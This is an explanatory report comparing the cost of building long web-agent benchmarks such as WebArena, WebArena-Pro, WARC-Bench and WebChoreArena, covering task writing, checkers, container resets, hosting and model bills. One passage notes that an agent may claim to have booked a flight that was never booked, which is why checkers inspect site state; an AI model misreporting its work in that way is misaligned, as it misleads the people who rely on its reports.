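# The cost of building long web-agent benchmarks by hand compared with archived and generated websites

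## What a web-agent benchmark is made of

A web agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by operating a web browser. It reads pages, clicks, types and switches tabs. A web-agent benchmark consists of a set of goals, the websites where agents pursue them, and a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and find out where agents fail. Some also train agents on them, using the score for each attempt as a reward.

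Building a web-agent benchmark involves supplying the websites, writing the goals and writing the code that checks the results. The websites then have to keep running for as long as anyone wants to repeat the test. The amount of work depends largely on where the websites come from. Some research groups run real web applications on their own machines. Others replay recordings of real pages, have a language model write new sites, or test the agent on the public internet.

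### What the agent sees and does

An agent works in a loop. The browser supplies an observation, the model picks an action, the browser carries it out, and the resulting page becomes the next observation. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) built a version of this loop that later benchmark builders often compare theirs with. Its agent receives the address of the current page, the list of open tabs and the content of the active tab. The content can come as a screenshot, as raw HTML, or as an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline that lists each element on the page with its role and text. Each element has a number, so if the "Add to Cart" button is number 1582, the agent can issue a click on 1582. It can also hover, type, press key combinations, open and close tabs, go back, or jump to an address.

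Web pages are long, and model providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes software that runs many benchmarks through one interface. The paper notes that a single page's accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens, and its raw HTML can exceed a million. The software also includes error messages in the agent's next observation, so an agent that tries to click a search button hidden behind an auto-complete menu can see that the click failed and try something else.

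A "step" usually means one trip round this loop, but it can include more than one action. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested models on *Odysseys*, a set of 200 tasks on the live internet, and found that GPT-5.4 issued 2.03 actions per step on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 always issued exactly one.

### The parts of a task

To add a task to BrowserGym, a programmer writes two functions. One logs in, creates any data the task needs, opens the first page and returns the goal. The other runs after every action, checks whether the agent has finished and returns its score. The website has to exist already, and something has to reset it afterwards. A task therefore needs five parts: an environment (one or more websites and their data), a written goal, a starting state, a checker and a reset.

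One WebArena task shows how the goal, environment and checker fit together. The goal is to post a question on a forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The environment is a Reddit-like forum with its own database, and the agent starts with a user account on it. The checker that Zhou and colleagues wrote finds the address of the newest post, confirms that the post is in the "nyc" section, then opens it and looks for the words "a car in NYC". It doesn't check how the agent reached the section, so an agent that used the search box and one that browsed the list of forums both pass.

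Checkers of this sort look at what happened to the website, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The reset matters for the same reason. An agent's question about the car stays in the forum after the run. Unless someone removes it, the next agent to attempt the task could do nothing and still pass, since the newest post already has the right words in the right place. Runs also need isolation, which means that one must not disturb another, even when both happen at the same time. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the newest large benchmark of this type, starts a fresh container (a packaged copy of the application and its data) for every task.

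Task writers often save effort with templates. The goal "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" becomes a template with blanks for the two site names, and each way of filling them gives another task. Zhou and colleagues made 812 tasks from 241 templates this way. Tasks from the same template can differ considerably in difficulty. For example, one template produces both a short task, copying a single named code repository, and a repetitive one, copying every repository that belongs to Facebook. Kerboua and colleagues still consider heavy use of templates a threat to variety, and wrote each of their 300 tasks separately.

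### Four kinds of environment

A self-hosted website is a working web application with its own database, running on the tester's machines. WebArena-Pro has 20 of them, each modelled on a familiar product. In one task, the agent opens one application to read a support ticket about VPN failures, then writes a page in another that summarises the ticket and names its owner. The application saves whatever the agent writes in a database, where a checker can find it.

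An archived page is a recording of a real page's files and network responses, which a browser can replay. It is usually stored as a WARC file, the standard web-archive format. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such recordings for goals like selecting 02/03/2025 as a start date. The page's own code runs during replay, so the calendar opens and responds to clicks, but anything that needs a response missing from the recording fails.

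A generated website is a working site that a language model has written for testing or training agents. *WebForge* (2026) describes a pipeline that automatically produces self-contained sites and simulates the disturbances agents meet on the real web. A site can be both generated and archived. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model write 62 sites full of menus, sliders and similar controls, then saved them in the same archive format as their real pages.

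A live website is a real site on the public internet that the tester does not control. One task in Odysseys requires the agent to list exactly ten New York knee surgeons in a spreadsheet and open each one's profile page in its own tab. The agent has to work with whatever those pages contain that day. Zhou and colleagues avoided live sites because of CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out) and because content changes without warning, so agents tested at different times can't be compared fairly. According to *WebForge*, nearly half the tasks in Mind2Web, a 2023 collection covering 137 real websites, expired within two years.

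### What counts as a long task

Zhou and colleagues called their tasks "long-horizon" in 2023. They told task writers that each task should take more than one or two actions, so posting a greeting on the science forum qualified but just clicking on the forum did not. Five computer science students attempted a sample of 170 tasks and completed 78% of them, taking 110 seconds per task on average. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the full set.

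In April 2026, Jang and colleagues wrote that web benchmarks had largely converged on short, single-site tasks, which the leading models had nearly mastered. That is a little unfair to WebArena, which includes a task where the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on a map and write the route into a code repository. But newer tasks are much longer. Instructions in Odysseys average 272 words, and Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 81 steps per task, under a cap of 100. A 100-step run lasted about half an hour. Runs were longer still in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that type commands into a terminal, averaging 88.9 minutes under a 90-minute limit. The term "long-horizon" is still used for older tasks too, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to WebArena's 812 tasks.

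*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) observes that benchmark builders report length either as the time a human expert needs or as the number of steps a model takes. A model's step count depends on the agent as well as the task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose measuring only the task, by the fewest effective actions a perfect agent would need. They count eight for buying wireless headphones for under $200. An agent that keeps failing at one small thing takes more steps, but the task is no longer than before. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a twenty-operation task that repeated failures stretch to eighty. Jang and colleagues do not know the minimum for their Odysseys tasks, so the figure of 81 steps depends on Opus 4.6 as much as on the tasks.

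Length can also come from gluing unrelated errands together. Wang and colleagues separate depth, where new steps go between existing ones and an agent cannot skip them, from breadth, where several independent tasks become one. In the case of breadth the minimum length is the sum of the parts plus some overhead for switching and rechecking:

H\*(combined) = H\*(1) + H\*(2) + … + H\*(k) + overhead

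One of the easy tasks in Odysseys is to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether a Dutch oven is available in light green, and find a video about installing a dishwasher part. It is long mostly because it covers several separate topics. "Long-horizon" ought to mean many steps that depend on one another, often across several pages or sites, and the surgeon task is closer to that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines the term similarly, by whether the outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors. The length of a task is separate from the length of a model's context, which is the amount of text it can attend to at once. As *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out, an agent can get through a long task on a short context if its software keeps summarising what has happened so far.

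A subtask is a short, self-contained piece of a longer job. Srivastava and colleagues define it as an unambiguous goal that a person can reach in 1 to 20 basic actions. Their example of a long-horizon task is ordering a pair of green Levi's jeans for under $50, which sounds much like the headphones purchase that Wang and colleagues counted at eight actions. The units differ, since a single "search" may take a click, some typing and a press of the Enter key, but the number of actions alone does not separate subtasks from long-horizon tasks. Unlike setting a date in a calendar, the jeans order also requires the agent to carry its choices across several pages and leave a record on the shop's server.

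### Where the money and hours go

The cost of a benchmark breaks down into four terms:

total cost = sites × cost per site + tasks × (writing + checking + review) + upkeep over time + runs × cost per run

The cost per site covers installing, recording or generating the site and filling it with data. It also includes a share of the cost of tools that serve every site, such as replay software. In the second term, "writing" means composing the goal and its starting state, "checking" means building the checker and any reference answer, and "review" means having someone else confirm that the task is possible and that the checker scores it correctly. Upkeep is the work of keeping old tasks valid, and it can lapse unintentionally. For example, when Srivastava and colleagues ran WebArena for comparison, they left out the map tasks because of technical difficulties with the map service.

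Runs are the easiest cost to estimate. Kerboua and colleagues paid between $166 and about $800 for one pass over their 300 tasks, depending on the agent, or $0.55 to $2.67 per task before hosting. Jang and colleagues put a 100-step run of Opus 4.6 at about $2.50, so one pass over all 200 of their tasks would cost up to $500. These figures cover one attempt per task, but Anthropic recommends several because agents' results vary between attempts. Running five agents three times each would cost about fifteen times as much.

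The formula also separates fixed cost from marginal cost, the cost of adding one more task or site once the system exists. A new task on a site that already works costs only its writing, checking and review, plus its share of later upkeep and runs. A new task on a new site adds the cost of the site. Benchmarks differ in how many tasks share that cost. WebArena has 812 tasks on six applications, by Kerboua and colleagues' count, or about 135 per application. WebArena-Pro has 15 per application, and WARC-Bench has 260 tasks on 29 real websites, or about nine per site. When 135 tasks share an expensive site, it adds little to the cost of each task, but all 135 test the agent on the same software. Reducing the cost of each site therefore matters most to builders who want many different sites.

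### The claim for archived pages

Srivastava and colleagues released WARC-Bench in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored within about 11% of each other on WebArena, in relative terms, but about 26% apart on WARC-Bench's archived pages. The researchers take the wider gap as a sign that their subtasks test abilities that WebArena mostly misses. They write that making long tasks like WebArena's equally comprehensive and diverse would take "a great deal of efforts" in creating tasks and maintaining environments, whereas adding an environment to WARC-Bench "simply means adding a new web recording".

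In terms of the formula, the claim is that archived pages sharply reduce the cost per site and the upkeep, and make it easier to add varied tasks. The passage gives no figures in hours or dollars for either approach. It also compares tasks of different sizes, since the archived pages are used for subtasks of at most 20 actions and the expensive alternative is a benchmark of whole errands.

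## Writing long web tasks by hand

WebArena is an example of the more expensive approach. Its builders installed the websites, filled them with data and wrote every task themselves. Their paper describes each stage of the work in detail.

### How WebArena came together

Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories, summarised the purpose of each, and sorted the sites into categories. The four that stood out were online shopping, social forums, software collaboration and online store management. They set up one site for each, then added a map, a calculator, a notepad, a copy of English Wikipedia and some user manuals. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), who include several of WebArena's builders, object in *The Agent Company* that such browser histories favour tasks that matter to computer science academics.

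Most of the software already existed. The shop runs on Adobe Magento, an open-source e-commerce platform, and the forum on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit. The code-hosting site is GitLab, and the map is OpenStreetMap. Zhou and colleagues wrote only the calculator and notepad from scratch.

Open-source applications come mostly empty, though, so the team then had to fill them with data. It added about 90,000 products to the shop, in more than 300 categories, with prices, pictures and reviews taken from real online stores. It filled the forum with 127,390 posts from 95 Reddit communities. For GitLab, it sampled 300 code repositories, including both popular projects and small personal ones. Storage limits confined the map to the north-eastern United States. The team therefore picked forums about north-eastern cities by hand, so that a task could begin on the forum and continue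 on the map.

Each main site also needed a user account with a history of activity. The shopper has placed more than 35 orders over two years, and the GitLab user maintains several popular projects. Without an order history, a question like "When was the last time I bought shampoo" would have no answer.

The authors wrote the goals themselves. They spent a few minutes exploring each site and could ask ChatGPT for ideas using a prompt that described the sites. They wrote each goal as a template, and the 241 templates yielded an average of 3.3 tasks each. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, one asks for the shop's contact number, which the site doesn't list, so the agent should answer "N/A".

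### One task from idea to finished check

In one WebArena task, the agent must compare walking and driving times from AMC Waterfront to Randyland, two landmarks in the Pittsburgh area. The idea is ordinary, and the two place names are the obvious parts to vary in a template. The map has to cover both places and offer walking and driving routes between them.

Someone then has to find the right answer. For questions like this one, two people each worked it out, and a third settled any disagreement. The answer here is 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car. A template saves little of this work, because every new pair of places has its own travel times.

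The last step in writing the task is to decide how to compare the agent's answer with the reference. A search for the text "2h58min" would reject "2 hours 58 minutes", and it would also accept an answer that swapped the two times. The checker therefore gives GPT-4 two reference statements, "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min", and GPT-4 judges whether the agent's answer means the same.

Tasks that change a website, like the forum post about needing a car in New York, need a program instead. Three of the authors, all proficient in JavaScript, wrote these programs. They had to complete each task and inspect the site's state along the way, and the group discussed difficult cases.

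The last step was a human test, in which five students completed 78% of their tasks. They did better on navigation and site changes (81%) than on questions (75%). Half of their failures were slips, such as giving the travel distance instead of the travel time. The other failures were further from what the task required. The test used one task from each of 170 templates, leaving out 71 templates and most of the individual tasks.

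Zhou and colleagues do not report how many hours any of this took.

### WebArena-Pro, three years later

Kerboua and colleagues used the same basic method in November 2026, with more sites and stricter selection. Nine of their 20 applications are adapted open-source programs. They built the other eleven as custom sites with AI assistance and human review, so even a benchmark with hand-written tasks now relies partly on AI for its websites.

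The team also had to fill these sites with content. A messaging application needs channels with members, and a file store needs folders that particular people share. The team wanted some tasks to depend on sound and video, so they collected freely licensed music, prepared video clips, and sorted through photographs by hand to remove duplicates and anything inappropriate or private. In one task, the agent must determine whether a video about electronic components shows any soldering. There is no mention of soldering in the transcript, so the agent has to look at the frames.

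An author writes each task in a dedicated interface by entering the goal, selecting the sites and drafting a rubric (a list of criteria for success). The rubric for one file-storage task requires the agent to view a project's chat history and create a file, under a given name, stating that the client meeting has moved to next Thursday.

An AI agent then attempts the drafted task. If it succeeds on the first attempt, the task is discarded as trivial. A second person tries each remaining task on the running application, confirms that it is possible, finalizes the rubric and checks the difficulty label. The final 300 tasks share no templates; 204 use a single site and 96 use two or more.

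OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 share the best score, 62.3%, under a limit of 50 browser actions per task. Tasks that cross between sites are harder for both agents. Codex completed 67.2% of the single-site tasks and 52.1% of the cross-site ones, while Claude Code completed 65.7% and 55.2%. Kerboua and colleagues give no human success rate for comparison.

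Because the authors discarded every task that one agent solved in a single attempt, the 62.3% score probably understates how often a good agent would complete the tasks that people first thought of. The filter is also noisy, since a task that the filtering agent solves half the time has an even chance of being kept.

Filtering also costs labour, because someone has to write the tasks that fail. If the filtering agent solves a share *s* of the drafts, then, ignoring other rejections:

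drafts needed per accepted task = 1 / (1 − s)

If task writers discard the drafts an agent solves, they have to write 1.25 drafts for each one they keep when the agent solves 20% of them, and 2.5 when it solves 60%. Hand-written tasks that challenge the best agents therefore get more expensive as agents improve, even if each draft takes no longer to write.

### Reported hours

Kerboua and colleagues do not report their hours either, but five other projects do. Xu and colleagues built a fictional software company with its own websites and simulated coworkers, where an agent browses, writes code and asks the coworkers for information. Twenty students, engineers and project managers worked on it for over two months.

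Two of the projects use the live web, so they had no sites to build. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) consists of long search tasks whose answers must cite their sources. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ask the agent to search the web and then turn what it finds into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google Workspace.

For *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) needed recordings of people doing long desktop tasks to test AI judges. They hired professional annotators through a vendor, who reported the hours for each stage. For *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote new tasks for WebArena's existing sites.

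| Project | Total hours | Output | Hours per item | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | about 3,000 | 175 tasks | about 17 | Designing tasks, adding data, writing set-up scripts and checkers, testing, review |
| Gill and colleagues | about 990 to 1,980 | 110 tasks | 9 to 18 (their estimate) | Creating a task from start to finish; no sites |
| *Mind2Web 2* | at least 1,000 | 130 tasks | at least 7.7 | Proposing, refining and validating tasks, writing judge scripts; no sites |
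| Lù and colleagues | 6,077.5 | 850 recordings | 7.15 | Inventing and recording tasks (4.00), first review (1.70), later reviews (1.45); no sites or checkers |
| Miyai and colleagues | over 300 | 532 tasks | about 0.6 | Writing and repeatedly checking tasks on existing sites |

These hours are not directly comparable. The 17 hours per task for Xu and colleagues is an average, and it probably overstates the time needed to add one more task. They write that "some of the more complex tasks" took more than 10 hours each. If only some tasks took that long, the average must include much work shared across tasks, such as preparing shared data and the final round of checks.

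Performing the tasks was a small part of the labour for Lù and colleagues. Their 850 recordings last 166 hours in total, or about 12 minutes each, but the annotation stage took four hours per recording, about 20 times as long. Review added more than three hours per recording. The whole project took three times the original estimate of 1,960 hours because calibrating the annotators' judgements led to extra rounds of review.

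The two live-web projects are the most relevant to the claim about archived pages because they needed roughly 8 to 18 hours per task without building any websites. A web recording reduces the work of supplying a site, but most of the work on tasks like these would remain, because someone still has to think of a long task, establish the right outcome and write a way to check it.

### Why longer tasks take more work

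Whoever writes a task has to carry it out at least once to know that it is possible. Longer tasks take longer to carry out, but the recordings suggest that this is a small part of the total time. Gill and colleagues describe other steps that can take up the rest. For each task, a person first makes a "gold standard" document, spreadsheet or slide deck, as an ideal agent would. Claude Code then drafts the checking program, and the draft "always contains mistakes or misses steps". The same person debugs it against the gold standard, and a second person reviews it and asks for fixes. The team then runs the program on work produced by a real browser agent, which exposes further bugs.

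Xu and colleagues similarly require whoever writes a task to supply screenshots showing that a correct attempt gets full marks. The lead authors review the code, and someone who did not create the task later checks the scoring again.

Much of this effort goes into intermediate facts. If a task involves finding a product's price, converting it to another currency and entering the result in a form, a mistake in the price makes every later step wrong. The author has to establish each of these facts and make sure it stays true, or write a checker that still works when it changes. Tasks in *Mind2Web 2* have an average of 34 separate lowest-level checks, and one task has 357.

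A rough calculation shows why careful review becomes more important. Suppose each fact in a task has a probability *p* of being wrong or ambiguous, and that these problems occur independently. The chance that a task with *n* facts has no problem at all is:

P(sound task) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, the chance that a task is sound falls from about 90% if it rests on five facts to about 50% if it rests on 34. To keep the longer tasks as reliable as the shorter ones, reviewers would have to cut the error rate per fact to about 0.3%, which means checking each fact more carefully as well as checking more facts. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent. Miyai and colleagues found errors or unfair scoring in about 20% of WebArena's tasks outside the map site, even though WebArena's tasks are fairly short.

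The author also has to rule out other reasonable outcomes. A request for the fastest flight from New York to Los Angeles is ambiguous if two flights take equally long. The WebArena-Pro version therefore specifies the first of the tied flights after sorting by "Fastest", as well as the date, cabin class and currency. In a task about average prices, some products appeared twice in the store's records, so Miyai and colleagues wrote in the instruction that a repeat "is a bug, so please ignore it". An author would probably think to add that only after doing the task and getting a confusing answer.

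Longer tasks also make the human test less informative. Seven people attempted a sample of 30 tasks from *Mind2Web 2*, with three people on each task. On average, they spent 18 minutes and visited about 110 pages per task, and they fully succeeded 54% of the time. Their most common mistake was to break one of the task's conditions, mainly because the work was tedious. For example, one person listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the task is faulty, and the builders have to read the attempts to find out whether it is. Xu and colleagues skipped the human comparison for lack of resources.

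The table can't show how much time each extra step adds, because the projects differ in many other ways. The desktop recordings have a median of 121 steps and took about 7 hours each. The best agent Xu and colleagues tested averaged 27 steps per task, counting each call to the model as one step, but those tasks took about 17 hours each to create. The amount of data and checking code a task requires seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps.

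### New tasks on old sites

Miyai and colleagues avoided the cost of building new websites by reusing four of WebArena's: the shop, its administration pages, the forum and GitLab. Ten authors wrote tasks. Three were assigned to each site, and one person worked on all four to keep the standard consistent. They tested early ideas on an agent running a Claude model to see what it struggled with, and adjusted the tasks accordingly. Then, over several rounds, they ran agents, studied the errors and rewrote the tasks.

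The new tasks are chores, such as going through the 600 most recent posts from an account and counting how many went to each forum. Another is finding the highest-rated home audio product in a price range, which means looking through every page of results. The tasks are long because of the volume of data that Zhou and colleagues had already loaded. A forum with a few dozen sample posts would have been enough for "post a greeting", but not for a task about 600 posts.

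This made the tasks much harder without any change to the software. GPT-4o completed 42.8% of WebArena's tasks in Miyai and colleagues' own tests, but at most 6.8% of the chores. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reached 48.3%. Eight students, attempting one task per template, scored 50.2%, and most of their failures came from miscounting or overlooking part of an instruction. An advantage of keeping the same sites is that a drop in an agent's score must come from the tasks rather than from unfamiliar pages.

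WebChoreArena took about 0.6 hours per task, which looks like roughly a thirtieth of the labour that The Agent Company needed. Reusing WebArena's sites explains only part of the difference. WebChoreArena's 532 tasks come from 117 templates, so each template took about 2.6 hours. Xu and colleagues wrote each task in The Agent Company separately, and their 17 hours per task is between six and seven times that figure. Many of WebChoreArena's tasks also end in a number or a name, which a program can compare with a stored answer, whereas many of The Agent Company's tasks need their own scripts to inspect files, websites and conversations. WebArena's builders never published how much work the sites took, so nobody can say how many hours reusing them saved.

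Reusing websites does not add variety to them. WebArena and WebChoreArena together contain 1,344 tasks, all on the same few applications. An agent's developers can learn the quirks of those applications and write them into its instructions. Miyai and colleagues gave their agents site-specific tips that OpenAI had written for WebArena. One tip was that hovering over the shop's top menu reveals subcategories, and another was that the shop marks undelivered orders as "processing". Such tips are fair if every agent gets them, but they make a score less informative about how an agent would handle a shop it has never seen.

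The old sites also limit which tasks anyone can write. Miyai and colleagues tried to write map tasks and gave up. The map essentially offers only two functions, finding a place and finding a route, and its search works for "cafe near NYU" but not for "Starbucks near NYU". Location searches stopped returning results in April 2025, which would also affect tasks like the walk from AMC Waterfront to Randyland.

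WebArena-Pro adds variety by including more applications, which costs more than writing more tasks for one application. Two of its applications, NextCloud and MyDrive, both store files but differ in their folders, permissions and page structures. An agent that has mastered one may therefore still fail on the other, which another 500 tasks on NextCloud alone would not reveal.

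## Hosting, resetting and running self-hosted websites

Each application in a benchmark also has to run somewhere for as long as people want to use it. WebArena's shop, for example, needs a web server, the store software, and a database of products and customer accounts. Builders package these as an image, a read-only template that other people can download. Starting the image creates a container, the running copy that the agent visits. Most benchmarks manage their images and containers with a program called Docker.

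### Disk space, start-up and logins

*Environments*, part of ServiceNow's documentation for WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, lists the sizes of the original benchmark's website images. The images for the shop, shop administration pages, forum and GitLab take up about 399 GB in total, including 155 GB for GitLab. ServiceNow, a business software company, also offers smaller images with the same content and functions that total about 76 GB.

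The size of a self-hosted benchmark depends more on its content than on the number of sites. WebArena-Pro's 20 applications total about 45 GB compressed. The video site, YT-Lite, takes up 30 GB and the photo library 7 GB, while the other 18 applications together take up less than 8 GB. Minerva-Lite, a university course site that Kerboua and colleagues built with AI assistance, is only 49 MB.

Before an agent can start a WebArena-Pro task, the benchmark software starts a new container, waits until the application responds, logs in through the ordinary login page and opens the task's first page. Kerboua and colleagues stored nearly all the data in the container images so that containers start quickly. The exception is ERPNext, a business-management application, which loads its data each time it starts.

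ServiceNow's slim images skip the login page by identifying the user in a header, a line of information that the browser sends with each request. Each container also includes a small control program, described in ServiceNow's *Environment Control*. The test software can use this program to check whether the site is working or to reset the site, regardless of how the application stores its data.

### How one run can spoil the next

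In one WebArena-Pro task, the agent has to report the closing date and status of a deal in PipeCRM, an application for tracking sales. The answers are February 21, 2025 and "open".

If the benchmark didn't reset PipeCRM between tasks, one agent's mistake could make a later agent fail. For example, an agent told to mark a different deal as won might click the wrong row and mark this deal instead. It would rightly fail its task, but the database would now list this deal as won. The next agent could find the deal, read the page correctly and report that the deal is won, but the checker would still accept only "open". The second agent's record would look like an ordinary wrong answer, so a researcher would have to compare the database with its original contents to find the cause.

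An agent that makes more stray changes spoils more of its own later tasks, and the number it spoils depends on task order, so these errors don't average out across agents.

In WebArena and WebChoreArena, changes made to the websites during one task remain for the next. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues partly deal with this in BrowserGym by restoring WebArena's containers before each new agent and running the tasks in an order that avoids known conflicts. A fixed order can account for the changes that tasks require, but not for those an agent makes by mistake, such as by clicking on the wrong row. It also slows testing, because only two to four WebArena tasks can run at once. On benchmarks without these conflicts, the same software can run up to 20 tasks at once on a laptop.

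Agents that share one copy of a site can interfere with each other. If two agents use the same shop account, one may find an item in its cart that the other added. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, found it impractical to run WebArena's tasks in parallel on a large scale, and also had trouble with changes left over from earlier runs. They measured how much their agent's success rate rose with up to ten attempts per task. Ten attempts at all 812 tasks would take 8,120 runs, so running only a few at a time is a serious limitation.

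WebArena-Pro avoids both problems by giving each task new containers. In the PipeCRM example, the deal would still be open in the second agent's database, whatever the first agent had done. Tasks can also run at the same time, since each has its own copy of the site.

Kerboua and colleagues don't report how long these resets take, but we can estimate it roughly from WebArena's shop, which Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) started in Docker in about 9 seconds in *WEBSERV*. If each task starts only the sites it uses, one pass through WebArena-Pro's 300 tasks needs at least 396 containers, because 96 tasks use more than one site. At 9 seconds per container, starting them all would take about an hour, or 6 minutes with ten tasks running at a time.

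The true figure could be lower, since most of WebArena-Pro's applications are far smaller than the shop. It could also be higher, since logging in takes extra time and Lu and colleagues used a large server that had already loaded the shop's files into memory. They cite a start-up time of about one minute for the original WebArena shop. At that rate, starting 396 containers one after another would take 6.6 hours.

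### Launching many copies with WEBSERV

A single evaluation may need a few hundred resets, but training an agent can need many thousands. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training software adjusts the model according to the scores. If attempts interfered with each other, the model would learn from misleading scores.

Lu and colleagues designed WEBSERV to make it practical to run separate copies of a website. Docker lets containers share the files in an image until one container changes a file. Docker then copies the whole file for that container, even if only a few bytes have changed. Every launch of WebArena's shop changes a file several gigabytes in size, so Docker has to copy that whole file each time.

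WEBSERV uses a different container manager, Incus, with a file system that tracks changes in small blocks. When a container changes part of the large file, the system stores new versions of only the affected blocks, and all the copies still share the rest. Incus can run existing Docker images, so nobody has to rebuild the websites.

Lu and colleagues compared the two methods by launching ten copies of the shop in sequence and averaging the last eight.

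| Per copy of the shop | Docker | WEBSERV |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 8.96 seconds | 1.78 seconds |
| New disk space | 6.78 GiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory | 1.63 GiB | 1.74 GiB |

WEBSERV launched the shop about five times faster and used roughly 240 times less new disk space. Two hundred copies would need about 5.5 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) of new disk space instead of more than 1,300 GiB.

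The method doesn't save memory. Two hundred copies would need nearly 350 GiB, which fits on the 1,024 GiB server that Lu and colleagues used but not on an ordinary workstation. They report that this server can run more than 200 containers at once.

The shop is also a favourable case, because its large file makes Docker's method especially wasteful. A small application like Minerva-Lite would benefit much less. Lu and colleagues give no launch or storage figures for GitLab or the forum. They also describe start-up as "sub-second", although their measured average was 1.78 seconds.

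WEBSERV can also copy a container while it is running, which is useful for long tasks. If an agent has spent 20 steps filling a cart, a researcher can save the shop at that point and test several next actions from the same state without repeating those steps each time.

### Missing maps and articles

Parts of WebArena have stopped working, even though its websites are hosted locally, which is supposed to protect them from change. The map, whose location search broke in 2025, has caused the most trouble. Srivastava and colleagues left out the map tasks, while Andreux and colleagues kept them but had to fix problems with the map by hand.

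In October 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues could run only 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks for *WEB$HELL*, their study of how agents read and operate web pages. The other 23 needed a collection of Wikipedia articles that the researchers could no longer download. ServiceNow lists a container image for the Wikipedia site, which suggests that the software was still available and only the articles were missing.

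Losing 23 tasks makes a small difference to the score. The best method that Kim and colleagues tested completed 67.9% of the remaining tasks. On the full set, it would have scored 66.0% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 68.8% if it had passed them all. That range could still change the order of two agents with similar scores. Comparing results across studies is even harder when one study leaves out the map, another leaves out Wikipedia and a third uses sites its researchers repaired.

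WebArena-Pro is less exposed to this kind of failure because its images include the music, videos and photographs its tasks need, but someone still has to keep those images available for download.

### What the models cost

The largest published costs are for the models that operate the agents. The table breaks down what Kerboua and colleagues paid for one pass over WebArena-Pro, including retries but not hosting. The last column shows each total cost divided by the number of tasks the agent completed.

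| Agent and model | Bill for 300 tasks | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | $166 | 62.3% | $0.89 |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | $340 | 60.7% | $1.87 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | $386 | 62.3% | $2.06 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | $689 | 55.7% | $4.13 |
| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | about $800 | 25.3% | about $10.50 |

All five agents used the same websites, so the nearly fivefold difference in the bills comes from the models and the software around them. Codex cost less than half as much as Claude Code, though it made slightly more tool calls per task (33.3 against 31.1). GenericAgent, BrowserGym's basic agent, was expensive partly because it often kept going without success, using all 50 steps in 155 of its 224 failed runs. The model that judged the results added less than $4 to each of the other four bills.

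The way an agent reads pages also affects the price. Kim and colleagues ran several agents on the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna. One saved pages as files and searched them for relevant passages, while another used text commands to work through each page's accessibility tree. These two completed almost the same share of WebArena-Verified tasks, 57.8% and 57.5%, but across that benchmark and another navigation test, the first cost an average of 2.4 cents per task and the second 4.4 cents.

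The cost of running a task grows faster than its number of steps. In their 2024 tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues paid $138.76 for WebArena's 812 tasks, or about 17 cents each, with an average of 6.8 steps. Tasks at the middle level of WorkArena, a benchmark built on ServiceNow's software, averaged 33.8 steps, about five times as many, and cost about $1.27 each, more than seven times as much.

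One reason is that agents usually send the model a record of their earlier steps each time they ask it for the next action. Suppose that each call includes *b* tokens of fixed instructions, and that every turn adds another *a* tokens to the record. Over *T* turns, the model reads:

total prompt tokens = bT + aT(T + 1)/2

Going from 10 turns to 30 triples the first part but multiplies the second by more than eight, so the total grows by a factor between those two.

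*WebForge* reports token counts for tasks at three levels of difficulty. Among the models with comparable data, prompt tokens grew five- to eightfold from the easiest level to the hardest. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the average number of turns roughly tripled, from 11.0 to 33.8, while prompt tokens per task rose about sixfold, from 260,000 to 1.6 million. The harder tasks also have more complex pages, so the growing record of earlier turns doesn't explain the whole increase.

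Cost doesn't always rise in proportion to the number of tokens, because many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and such text makes up most of an agent's record. Kerboua and colleagues note that their costs depend on how much of this discount each agent received.

### Which costs depend on the website

Model providers charge about the same for reading a page whether it comes from a self-hosted site, a recording or the live internet. Replacing WebArena's shop with an archived copy would remove the database, the containers and the resets, but the model bill would be the same if the agent read the same pages and took the same steps.

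The environment has a larger effect on time. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it accounts for about 34% of the time an evaluation on WebArena takes, and the model accounts for the rest. The estimate comes from a single agent's logs, so the share would be different for another agent. It would rise to about half if the model ran twice as fast and the environment's speed stayed the same.

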